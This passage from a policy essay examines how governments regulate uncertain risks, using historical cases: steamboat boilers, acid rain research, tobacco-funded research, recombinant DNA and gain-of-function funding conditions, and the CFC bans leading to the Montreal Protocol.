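The research even led officials towards a device that failed. Bernhardt argues from Treasury records that Bache, who thought heat was the ultimate cause of explosions, planned the experiments from early on around a replacement for the ordinary safety valve that would respond to heat instead of pressure. An inventor, Cadwallader Evans, turned this idea into a "safety guard" that used the same kind of soft alloy as the French device. The Act of 1852 did not explicitly require the guard, but the Treasury had it installed on hundreds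 of steamboats by 1855. Engineers called it "humbug" and resented losing control of their machinery, and by the early 1860s they had got rid of it. They were not neutral, since they sometimes wanted dangerous pressures to get through a strong current. But the guard apparently did not work well, and their objections deserved a hearing. Bache's work gave the government expertise in steam and metals, but officials had to learn from the engineers how crews actually ran a boat. Some of these engineers helped Congress revise the law and later became inspectors.

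### Acid rain

Coal-burning power stations release sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which form acids in the atmosphere and return to the ground in rain and snow. Scientists began to worry about the effects in the 1970s. J. Laurence Kulp recalls in *Acid Rain*, a 1990 Cato Institute article, that they suspected damage to lakes, crops, forests, buildings and human health but had very little data. According to the National Academies, President Jimmy Carter proposed a ten-year research programme in August 1979, and Congress authorised it in June 1980. This time the government set the research questions itself, asking what caused acid rain, what harm it did and how to control it.

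The resulting National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) published an interim assessment in late 1987 and its final findings in 1990. The Bangor Daily News article *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster* puts the program's cost at $537 million.

NAPAP's scientists attributed most of the acidification of lakes and streams in the eastern United States to air pollution from burning fossil fuels, a link that the industries responsible had disputed. They also found that only 4 per cent of the lakes they sampled were acidic, and no evidence of harm to crops. Reason's *No Pap* (1990) concluded that the results had something to upset everyone, while the Bangor Daily News said they had something to please everyone. NAPAP called acid rain a long-term problem that needed pollution controls, though not an environmental crisis. Supporters of steep cuts in sulphur dioxide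 welcomed this, and so did critics who thought that severe controls could cost as much as $5 billion a year. Ten years of work had narrowed the dispute about the facts, but the two sides could still disagree about what to do.

By then the political decision was well advanced. President George H. W. Bush had proposed large cuts in 1989, and both houses of Congress had passed versions of the Clean Air Act Amendments by the end of May 1990. Bush signed the law that November, so the final assessment came out in the same year as the law it was supposed to inform. Earlier results may well have influenced Congress, but it had settled the main question, whether to require cuts at all, before it could have made much use of the complete findings.

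Later judgements of NAPAP differ. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* presents it as a model of cooperation between science and government and treats the 1990 law as its legacy. *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls* credits NAPAP with significant scientific contributions but finds key gaps in its assessment of costs and benefits, the part that mattered most for policy. The two views are compatible, because NAPAP's scientists learned a great deal about how acid rain affects lakes, but Congress also needed to know the cost and benefit of removing each ton of sulphur dioxide.

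Some of that knowledge came only from regulating. The 1990 law let power companies trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, so that companies able to cut pollution cheaply could cut more. The White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health* reports that emissions later fell well below the law's targets, at a fraction of the predicted cost. Studying lakes could not have revealed this. Fisher and Hanemann would call it dependent learning, though here people learned by using the rule rather than the risky technology. When officials overestimate a rule's cost, they also make delay look better than it is, because they overestimate the money that a study might save.

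NAPAP informed the debate, but its ten-year timetable gave opponents of controls a respectable reason to wait. The harm from the delay is uncertain. The small share of acidic lakes suggests that damage to fresh water was limited, but the White House also credits the law with benefits to human health, which people did not receive while Congress waited.

After 1990, Congress used research differently, to assess a rule already in force. It renewed the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program under the new law and, according to the programme's report to Congress, asked for periodic reports on the costs, benefits and effectiveness of the acid rain controls. Legislators could use the findings to decide whether to tighten or loosen the controls.

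### Research paid for by the tobacco industry

By the early 1950s, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies*, the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton advised American cigarette companies not to deny the findings but to create doubt by saying that more research was needed. On its advice, the companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. By their own figures, they spent more than $300 million on its research over about 40 years. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* notes that publishing the sum was itself good publicity, because the industry seemed to be investing heavily in making tobacco safe. The council closed only under a legal settlement in 1998.

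Much of the science was real. *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry* (2024) mentions the council's boast that it had helped pay for Baruj Benacerraf's immunology research, which won a Nobel prize. But that research did not help anyone decide whether cigarettes cause cancer. In 1963 Covington & Burling, a law firm that worked for the industry, described most of the committee's research as broad and basic and "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory". The committee looked for other explanations of cancer instead.

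The industry told the public that it chose projects through scientific review. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) uses internal documents, some from an anonymous source, to show that industry lawyers helped choose them. Gladys Kessler, the judge in a federal case against the companies, called the committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle". The companies used similar methods from the 1970s, when, according to the European Environment Agency, they influenced how researchers collected, interpreted and published data on second-hand smoke.

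The tobacco companies had good reason always to prefer another study, because delay harmed smokers while strict rules would have reduced the companies' sales. The companies gained from any study that delayed regulation and cost less than the profits it protected, no matter how likely it was that cigarettes were deadly and even if the study produced no answer.

Public funding removes that incentive, because a research agency does not earn money from the product. Freeman, Vittiglia and Winstanley (2019), in *Mechanisms of influence*, warn that manufacturers who study the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest that can bias both findings and interpretations. But a government that fears offending an industry, or does not want to spend money on inspectors, may also find an unfinished study convenient. The European Environment Agency also expects public health groups to emphasise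 harm, just as it expects industry groups to play it down.

### Telling study from delay

A deadline is the easiest sign to check. The tobacco companies never set a date by which they would accept an answer. Ingham seems not to have set one either, and Bache's group took almost seven years. NAPAP had a ten-year timetable from the start, which at least made it awkward to ask for another ten years.

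Deadlines achieve little, though, when nobody has to act on the result. The House received the boiler report in 1836 and passed nothing until the *Moselle* exploded. In 1980 Congress could have set a threshold for controls, for example by requiring power stations to cut emissions if research showed that they had acidified more than a certain share of lakes. It would then have had to argue about the threshold before anyone knew which side the findings would favour. Without a threshold, each side could interpret the figure of 4 per cent as it liked.

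Who pays for the research and what they stand to lose also matter, but outsiders may not be able to find out how a funder chooses projects. The tobacco lawyers' part in the selection became public only decades later. A better check is to look at the projects and ask what result would count against the funder's position. Anyone who did this with the tobacco committee's list in 1960 could have noticed that few of the projects could have shown that cigarettes cause cancer. The amount of money and the reputation of the scientists are much poorer guides. Bache overturned several theories of boiler explosions on a budget of about $1,500, and the tobacco companies could point to a Nobel prize.

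Even an honest study may not be worth waiting for, because some rules prevent harm when no one fully understands its cause. A boiler that splits under a pressure test is unsafe whether or not anyone can explain the last explosion. But a cut in sulphur dioxide would not have helped the lakes if something else had been acidifying them. Congress therefore had a better reason to wait for research on acid rain in 1980 than on boilers in 1830.

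## Attaching safety conditions to research money: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

The scientists who burst boilers and sampled lakes were studying dangers that other people had created, but in some fields the research itself may be the danger. A government that funds such research can write safety rules into its grants before it has a finished study or a law. The United States did this in 1976 for recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. Since 2014 it has tried to do the same for gain-of-function research, which can make viruses and bacteria more dangerous, and it has repeatedly rewritten those rules.

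### How a grant carries a safety rule

The funder publishes its rules and makes compliance a term of every award. An institution that accepts the money sets up a committee to apply them. Under NIH's rules, this is an institutional biosafety committee, which must review and approve experiments with recombinant DNA. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* puts the minimum at five members, including two from outside the institution who represent the local community. Under the current terms (NIH, 2026), the institution must register its committee with the agency, report serious accidents and violations within thirty days, and report some exposures to dangerous organisms immediately.

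A single NIH grant for recombinant DNA research brings all such research on a campus under the rules, so a breach by one laboratory can put other laboratories' funding at risk as well as its own. This gives the university a reason to make its staff follow the rules, and NIH can manage with few inspectors. It also gives the university a reason to keep quiet about a breach. The outside members of its biosafety committee and the public's right to request accident reports under freedom-of-information law offer some protection against that.

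### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA research first caused alarm in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how she mentioned the plan at a summer course taught by Robert Pollack, who feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people and urged Berg to stop the work. Mertz gave up the experiment. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to put frog DNA into bacteria, which copied it. This suggested that bacteria might also copy genes for toxins or cancer.

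That summer, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the risk. The Academy set up a committee under Berg, and in July 1974 the committee published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria a type of drug resistance their species did not already have. The other would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. The committee also asked NIH to appoint advisers who would write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. Nobody could enforce the pause, yet Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, finds that every researcher observed it.

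About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. They agreed to end the pause and to match the precautions for each experiment to its risk. The risks were all hypothetical. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind. He voted against the organisers' final document, as did Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

### The Guidelines of June 1976

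NIH had set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974. The committee, made up mostly of biomedical researchers, went through three versions as it turned the conclusions of the Asilomar meeting into detailed rules. Donald Fredrickson, then NIH director, writes drily in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that its members had succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". The law did not require him to consult anyone else, but he held a public hearing in February 1976 because he expected to have to defend the rules against critics and perhaps in court. He issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976.

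The Guidelines combined two kinds of protection. Physical containment keeps an organism inside the laboratory. It had four levels, from P1, for organisms that scientists considered harmless, to P4, which required airlocks, elaborate ventilation and protective clothing. Biological containment means working with strains of bacteria or viruses that are unlikely to spread to people if they escape. Scheffler (2025) points out in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that requiring both was an admission that physical containment might fail. The Guidelines also prohibited some experiments altogether.

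Fredrickson chose guidelines over regulations. The Guidelines mostly used "should" and only occasionally "shall", and he expected the rules to change as biologists learned more. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that scientists would follow guidelines out of professional obligation as well as fear of losing funding, and that NIH could revise guidelines more easily than regulations, which mattered in a fast-moving field.

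At first the Guidelines bound only NIH-funded researchers, who did most but not all of the affected work in the United States. In the autumn of 1976 a committee of federal agencies met at President Gerald Ford's request, and the agencies that funded research agreed to impose the same rules on their own grantees. This meant a biologist could no longer avoid the rules by applying to a different agency. The rules still did not bind companies or anyone else who worked without federal money.

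### A city writes its own law

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its first hearing on recombinant DNA on the day the Guidelines came out, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in the city, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had learned about it from a newspaper. He asked whether the work would be safer in a P4 laboratory in some isolated part of the country. The council imposed a moratorium, which some historians say lasted three months and others say lasted six. It also appointed a review board of local people, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board spent five months questioning experts on both sides.

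In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH rules and some stricter ones of its own. The council put this advice into an ordinance, which banned P4 work, required "strict conformity" with the Guidelines and created a city committee to oversee the universities' committees. A condition on federal grants thus became law for everyone in Cambridge. David Baltimore, a Nobel prize-winning virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that the ordinance forbade experiments that the NIH allowed. But after hearing the evidence, the ordinary citizens on the board had reached a position fairly close to that of the experts at Asilomar, without the panic that many scientists had feared.

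### Why companies stayed outside federal rules

In 1977 the committee of federal agencies concluded that only a statute could extend the Guidelines to all research in the country. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes proposals ranging from a total moratorium pending a risk assessment to licences for laboratories. Two major bills got through committee in 1977 and 1978, but neither reached the House or Senate floor. In January 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced a milder bill that would have required people not covered by the Guidelines to notify the government of their work in genetic engineering. This requirement would have produced evidence and been easy to obey, but Congress took no action on the bill either.

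Fredrickson attributes the failure of the early bills largely to an intense campaign by scientists alarmed at the proposed penalties. The National Library of Medicine stresses divisions in Congress, where some members trusted scientists to regulate themselves and others preferred to leave the matter to local governments. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* adds that the bills failed partly because the Guidelines were working. These explanations are compatible, and the last one points to a general weakness of funding conditions. If a condition seems to be working, legislators feel less need for a law, even though a law would reach people the condition doesn't cover.

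Most companies chose to follow the Guidelines, according to Johnson. The National Library of Medicine says instead that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled them to. Johnson's account seems more likely, since she was writing at the time, and Fredrickson describes using those agencies' powers only as an option explored in place of a new law. Voluntary compliance was awkward for companies because NIH had limited power to protect any trade secrets they sent it for review.

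Patents offered another possible means of control. Stanford had applied to patent the basic technique in November 1974, and Cohen later told fellow scientists that the university would require licensed companies to obey the Guidelines. Yi finds little evidence that anyone effectively regulated use of the technique during the commercial race that followed. He notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the safety rules while trying to clone the gene for insulin.

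The federal Guidelines covered most recombinant DNA work in 1976, but companies that they did not bind were soon doing most of it. Scheffler reports that commercial applications quickly came to make up 95 per cent or more of all use of recombinant DNA.

Local law filled some of the gap, and some companies wanted it to. When the biotechnology company Biogen was looking for an American laboratory in 1980, an investor warned it about the rules in Cambridge. But its American scientific advisers wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, and nobody knew what rules neighbouring towns would adopt. Cambridge had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and Biogen worked with the city to revive it. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but refused a full permit review every year because that would have let the city close a plant on which it had spent millions of dollars.

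Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried the neighbouring city of Somerville, which had no rules. Residents objected, the city seemed ready to consider a ban, and the company left. It moved to Boston and then, in 1982, to Cambridge. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had passed rules of their own. In California, by contrast, Genentech and Cetus both chose towns where they expected less interference. The Boston companies may have been more willing to accept regulation because they needed to be near two particular universities, which gave Cambridge bargaining power that few towns have.

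### Thirty months to change a guideline

Within six months of their release, the Guidelines clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who wrote them had taken too little advice from experts on infection, who knew that *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain used in about 80 per cent of studies, was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. But the Guidelines contained no procedure for changing them, and Fredrickson admits that for two and a half years they were "practically frozen".

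The advisory committee began revising the Guidelines in January 1977 and published a draft that September. NIH then held a hearing and consulted more experts on viruses and plant diseases. It published a second draft in July 1978, held another hearing and read 170 letters. Federal law also required agencies to publish a study of any action that might significantly affect the environment. NIH had issued the original Guidelines before completing one, because scientists were beginning to ignore the agreement made at Asilomar. In May 1977 opponents brought two lawsuits. The revised Guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979.

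The guidelines included a procedure for future changes. NIH had to publish a proposal at least thirty days before a committee meeting, the committee debated it in public, and the director decided. After that, revisions came much faster.

| Date | What NIH changed |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Exempted many experiments, reduced containment for others and added the procedure for amendment |
| January 1980 | Reduced physical containment for some work with *E. coli* K-12 and let many researchers notify only their local committee |
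| November 1980 | Reduced containment for additional host cells and changed the notification rules again |
| July 1981 | Exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Revised the rules again but kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

NIH took two years to revise the guidelines for the first time, then revised them three more times between January 1980 and July 1981. The slow first revision shows that calling the rules guidelines was not enough to make them easy to change. Guidelines are still generally easier to change than a regulation, which an agency usually has to amend through formal rulemaking, or a statute, which only the legislature can amend. If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into law, biologists might have had to follow them long after NIH thought them unnecessary. A legislature can reduce that danger by making the rules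 temporary, as the first of the twelve bills, which Fredrickson's staff drafted, would have done.

All the main revisions loosened the rules, as most of the scientists bound by them wished, so they are weak evidence of how easily NIH could have made the rules stricter. In 1981 Baltimore and a colleague proposed loosening the rules further, into a voluntary code with no penalties, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for grantees.

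### The evidence for relaxing the rules

The case for the first relaxation rested mainly on expert judgement. Specialists in infection thought K-12 unlikely to cause an epidemic, and no experiment had yet done harm, though researchers had been working under strict containment. European scientists also pressed for looser rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that NIH adopted most of their recommendations and suggested that the burden of proof should now fall on those who wanted special precautions.

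Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, had designed a direct test that exposed mice to *E. coli* carrying DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice. In March 1978, a federal court rejected one of the 1977 lawsuits, which had been filed to stop this study. In 1979, the two men and their colleagues reported that live bacteria carrying the viral DNA on a plasmid had not infected the mice. By then the first relaxation was in force. NIH did not propose a broader programme of risk assessment until April 1979.

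The National Library of Medicine observes that in three decades of research nobody accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen. This doesn't show that the precautions worked, because there may have been nothing to prevent. Grace judges that most of the precautions, especially the pause, were useful only if the risk was real, but that better laboratory safety had value either way. The early caution still seems reasonable to me. It delayed some experiments by a few years, but scientists could do them later, so most of the loss was recoverable. The case is much weaker for keeping the strictest rules in place for thirty months, when NIH knew after six that they needed revision.

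### Scientists as judges in their own cause

Critics objected to the questions scientists asked and to who answered them. At the opening of the Asilomar conference, Baltimore ruled out discussion of two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of the technique. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss both eugenics and who should control research, but did not invite him. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, told the participants in an open letter that the public should take part in such decisions.

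The organisers could defend leaving out the wider questions on practical grounds. They had three and a half days to agree on laboratory precautions, and a debate about eugenics would not have helped anyone decide what equipment a laboratory needed. But few participants knew about Stanford's patent application, and if they had discussed commerce, they might have noticed sooner that rules attached to grants would not cover most of the industry.

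The biochemist Erwin Chargaff raised a different objection, that NIH had an irreconcilable conflict of interest because it would be regulating research it also paid for and wanted to succeed. Roy Curtiss, a biologist in the field, warned at the public hearing that people might see the scientists who wrote the rules as having a stake in them, and suggested consulting a wider group. At the end of 1978 the government added fourteen members to the advisory committee, including six who were not biologists. Fredrickson had doubts about bringing in laypeople but later supported it because it eased the political tension.

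Despite its conflict of interest, the committee wrote rules that its own members soon considered too strict, partly because it lacked experts on infection. This suggests that narrow membership was at least as serious a problem as self-interest, although self-interest may explain why scientists pressed so hard for the later relaxations. The committee may also have been strict in 1976 because it feared legislation. Whatever the committee's motives, NIH could not easily prove its impartiality to outsiders while it controlled both the grants and the rules.

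### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2025

Gain-of-function research has raised the same conflict of interest. In this research, scientists alter a virus or bacterium so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. They do this to predict how pathogens may evolve and to design vaccines, but an accident could start the kind of outbreak they want to prevent. In October 2014 the White House halted new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in these ways. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department adopted a new review system.

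Under that system, a government panel reviewed the riskiest proposals before NIH funded them. Reason (2025) reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all proceed unchanged. Few proposals may have been dangerous, but outsiders could not tell because the agency that wanted to fund the work also decided which proposals the panel saw.

NIH told its grantees that the government had merged four earlier policies into one in May 2024. The new policy was meant to clarify which experiments needed extra review, but it still left that decision to the funding agencies. According to Reason, the incoming Trump administration suspended it in January 2025, before it took effect.

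On 5 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. Two days later NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would accept no new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and intended to suspend funding for current projects. In June it sent a second notice telling grantees to identify any further projects that met the order's definition. The deadline was the end of the month, thirteen days away according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'*. Scientists had little time to work out whether the definition covered their work, and the policy that would define the terms properly was still more than a year away.

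### The policy of July 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research meets this definition if it is capable of causing serious harm to society and it aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the same outcomes. Agencies may fund this work only after a new review body has recommended it.

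The scientist must first state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps assess the risks and benefits and draw up a plan for avoiding prohibited work. The funding agency sends the assessment to the review body, which should normally answer within 90 days. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is outside the policy. If funded research unexpectedly moves into either category, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

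A single review body will serve all federal agencies, and its members must have no conflicts of interest. This partly answers Chargaff's objection. But the funding agencies set up the body and make the decisions themselves after considering its recommendations. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced bills to create an independent agency for such reviews, and Reason notes that oversight from outside the department that funds the research would require Congress to act.

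Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Funded institutions must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue those who obtain its money through false statements. An institution that knowingly gives a false assurance may therefore face a lawsuit as well as the loss of its grants.

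The policy also covers some privately funded work. An institution that takes federal life-science money must look for dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research that others fund on its premises, and report it every year to its main federal funder. The funding condition therefore includes a rule that produces evidence. This is weaker than the 1976 approach as NIH now applies it, because the NIH Guidelines impose safety rules on privately funded recombinant DNA work at such institutions. The new policy requires them to assess and report the private work but only encourages them to stop it.

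A company with no federal money has no duty even to report. The policy encourages it to adopt similar precautions and warns that not doing so may affect its chances of federal funding later. In the first footnote, the U.S. Government concedes that stopping all such research by American organisations will require "additional statutory action", and a group of officials is to consider possible laws and regulations. In 1977, the committee of agencies also concluded that controlling all recombinant DNA research would require new legislation.

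Many scientists dislike the policy. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argues that it defines several categories of research broadly and that shutting them down would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, who would rather spend money on safe facilities and training. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar worries about preparedness. The policy permits the development of essential medical products, so how much it weakens outbreak response will depend on how reviewers treat the basic research that comes before a vaccine.

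The complaint about wording is harder to answer. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that vague language will make it less clear what the government will fund. The government bans research that poses a "substantial risk" of an outcome but may fund research that "could potentially" produce it, so the difference between the two phrases matters a great deal. A university that could lose five years of funding may well abandon harmless projects close to the boundary. The officials who wrote the policy had reason to avoid a precise list of organisms and experiments, since a researcher can get around a list by choosing a pathogen that isn't on it. Clear examples in the guidance and quick answers from the review body would help.

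That guidance has been slow to arrive. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set deadlines of 18 October for the review body and 17 November for agencies' guidance, and kept suspect projects on hold until both were in place. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still described those projects as paused and showed no NIH guidance on the policy. Some had been waiting since June 2025, and for their scientists a seventeen-month pause is hard to distinguish from a ban, even if the review body would eventually approve the work.

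NIH is also preparing to replace the recombinant DNA Guidelines after fifty years. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposed a policy that would cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as modified organisms and would reduce paperwork for low-risk research. Compliance would still be a condition of funding, and the policy would apply to all such laboratory work at any institution that receives NIH money. NIH also asked the public how it could encourage institutions without NIH money to comply voluntarily. Comments closed on 19 October, and the draft was still under consideration in late November.

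### When a funding condition works

The American rules on recombinant DNA worked best while the government paid for most of the risky research. They lost much of their reach when companies took up the technique, and NIH could not fix that by improving the rules. A government funder therefore needs to watch its share of the spending, which is already small in frontier AI, as well as its grantees' behaviour.

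The recipients must also find the money hard to replace. A university that depends on federal grants in many departments will accept considerable inconvenience to keep them, but a company with private investors can decline a grant. Scientists can sometimes move their work elsewhere. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and one of Biogen's founders, feared that the Cambridge rules would delay him, so he did important gene-cloning experiments at a British government laboratory.

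A funder can influence companies it does not fund by setting conditions on what its grantees buy. By July 2027, federally funded institutions will have to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that comply with a new national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School's list. Suppliers that want these customers will then have a commercial reason to comply, even if they have never applied for a grant.

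The funder must also be able to revise the rule quickly, because it is acting before anyone understands the risk and will probably get some details wrong. *Pathogen Security* counts this flexibility as a main advantage of guidelines. NIH had it only after 1979, when it adopted a procedure for revising its rules with public notice and open debate. The gain-of-function rules have also changed quickly, but mostly through orders from a new administration, and scientists have had to stop work while officials settled the details. Biogen accepted strict rules in Cambridge on the understanding that the city would not reopen its permit every year. A laboratory planning a five-year study of a dangerous virus needs a similar assurance, or at least advance notice of what evidence would lead the funder to change the rules.

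## Passing binding law before the science is settled: ozone, embryo research and modified organisms

A company that takes no federal money can ignore the NIH Guidelines, and only a law can change that. Legislators often hesitate to pass one while scientists disagree about whether a danger exists or how large it is, but they have options between banning an activity and leaving it alone. They can ban only the uses that are easiest to replace, or require a licence so that an authority judges each project. They can also draw a bright line, a limit so plain that anyone can tell when someone crosses it, or set a schedule of restrictions that experts review every few years.

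The solvent example shows why it makes sense to ban replaceable uses first. At even odds that the solvent was dangerous, and with a tenth of the harm occurring during a free study, studying first cost $20 million on average and an immediate ban cost $30 million. Now suppose that half the harm comes from uses with a cheap substitute, and that ending those uses costs only $3 million of the $30 million. Banning them at once and studying before deciding on the rest costs $19 million on average. If a slower study allowed a fifth of the harm to occur, this mixed policy would cost $21.5 million and studying first would cost $25 million.

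### The American ban on CFC spray cans

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. There they break down and release chlorine, which destroys ozone without being used up. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

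Congress held its first hearings that December. By mid-1975 a White House task force had called CFCs "a legitimate cause for concern" and recommended regulation if the National Academy of Sciences agreed (Pielke and Betsill, 1997, *Policy for science for policy*). The Academy's report, published in September 1976, backed the hypothesis and put the eventual loss of ozone at 7.5 per cent. According to NJIT's chronology, *Additional Dates of Interest*, the Academy advised the government to postpone regulation. But that December Russell Train, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said it had recommended selective regulation within two years (Train, 1976, *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*). Both accounts can be right if the Academy wanted rules soon but not immediately.

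Three agencies started with aerosols. From 15 October 1978, manufacturers could no longer make CFCs for most aerosols. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) lists the exemptions, including some inhaled medicines and sprays for aircraft maintenance. Most spray cans already used other propellants, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) expected the ban to affect a third to a half of the 2.4 billion cans Americans bought each year. Many companies had switched to other gases or to pumps before they had to, and CFC emissions from aerosols had already fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

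The ban cut aerosol use of CFCs by about 95 per cent and eliminated nearly half of American CFC consumption, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993). It did not cover refrigeration, foam or solvents, and these uses grew so fast that by 1985 the country was consuming more CFCs than before 1974. A ban on replaceable uses can therefore give a government time, but it has to use that time to deal with the remaining uses.

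The scientific estimates kept changing in the meantime. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that a second Academy panel raised the predicted loss to 16.5 per cent in 1979, while a British government report expressed doubt that such figures meant much. In 1982 the Academy suggested that the threat was somewhat smaller than it had thought.

### A duty to act on a stated level of proof

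In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require EPA to regulate any substance whose effect on the ozone layer "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Congress thus set the level of proof needed for regulation before it knew what later studies would find. In October 1980 EPA acknowledged the danger and called for a freeze on CFC production.

President Ronald Reagan's appointees did not want to go further, and two members of Congress tried and failed to remove the duty from the Act. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, then threatened to sue EPA for failing to do what the Act required. EPA considered withdrawing its 1980 statement, but to defend the withdrawal in court it would have needed evidence that CFCs were safe, and some of its scientists objected. The group sued in November 1984. In a December 1985 settlement, EPA agreed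 to do more research on regulation and to take part in international talks.

Pielke and Betsill think the 1977 duty explains why research led to action on ozone but not, for most of the 1980s, on acid rain. The acid rain programme's managers neglected its mandate to assess policies, and nobody sued. This persuasively explains why the United States returned to the negotiations, but it explains less about the cuts that followed. The settlement did not require any cuts, and Pielke and Betsill also credit the small number of CFC producers and the arrival of substitutes.

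### The Antarctic hole and the Montreal Protocol

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later the British scientist Joe Farman and his colleagues reported that October ozone over Antarctica had fallen 40 per cent by 1984. Scientists disagreed about the cause. As late as December 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency assumed in a proposed rule that CFCs had not caused the loss.

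By then DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had changed its position. For years it had argued that regulators should wait, because ozone would decline slowly and research would soon provide answers. In a statement of September 1986, it still saw no immediate danger and noted that measurements showed no lasting change in total global ozone over 20 years. But it now expected the main uncertainties to last for many years, perhaps decades. All the models predicted serious losses if emissions grew to three to five times their current level, and nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. DuPont therefore supported a worldwide limit while research continued. Its reasoning about the value of information was sound, though it may also have seen a commercial advantage in a treaty that created demand for its substitutes.

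The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They agreed to freeze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and by 50 per cent from mid-1998. They also agreed to freeze consumption of halons, which were used in fire extinguishers.

| Date | What scientists had established | What was still open |
|---|---|---|
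| 1974 | A plausible chemical mechanism | Whether it operated in the real atmosphere, and how strongly |
| 1978 | Expert support for the mechanism, with a predicted loss of 7.5 per cent | The size of the effect, since nobody had measured a loss |
| 1985 | A severe seasonal loss over Antarctica | Its cause |
| 1987 | Agreement among models that rapid growth in CFCs would do serious damage | What a safe level was, what caused the hole, and whether ozone was declining elsewhere |

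### How the cuts became a phase-out

Halving CFC use was a compromise that the negotiators expected to revisit. Article 6 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988) requires member countries to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that. Before each review, they must appoint expert panels, which have a year to report.

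The countries can then tighten the limits on any listed chemical through an "adjustment". Someone has to propose it at least six months before the meeting. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as the countries in that majority account for at least half of total consumption. The decision binds every country, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the countries receive notice. Adding a new chemical is slower, because it requires an amendment that each country has to ratify.

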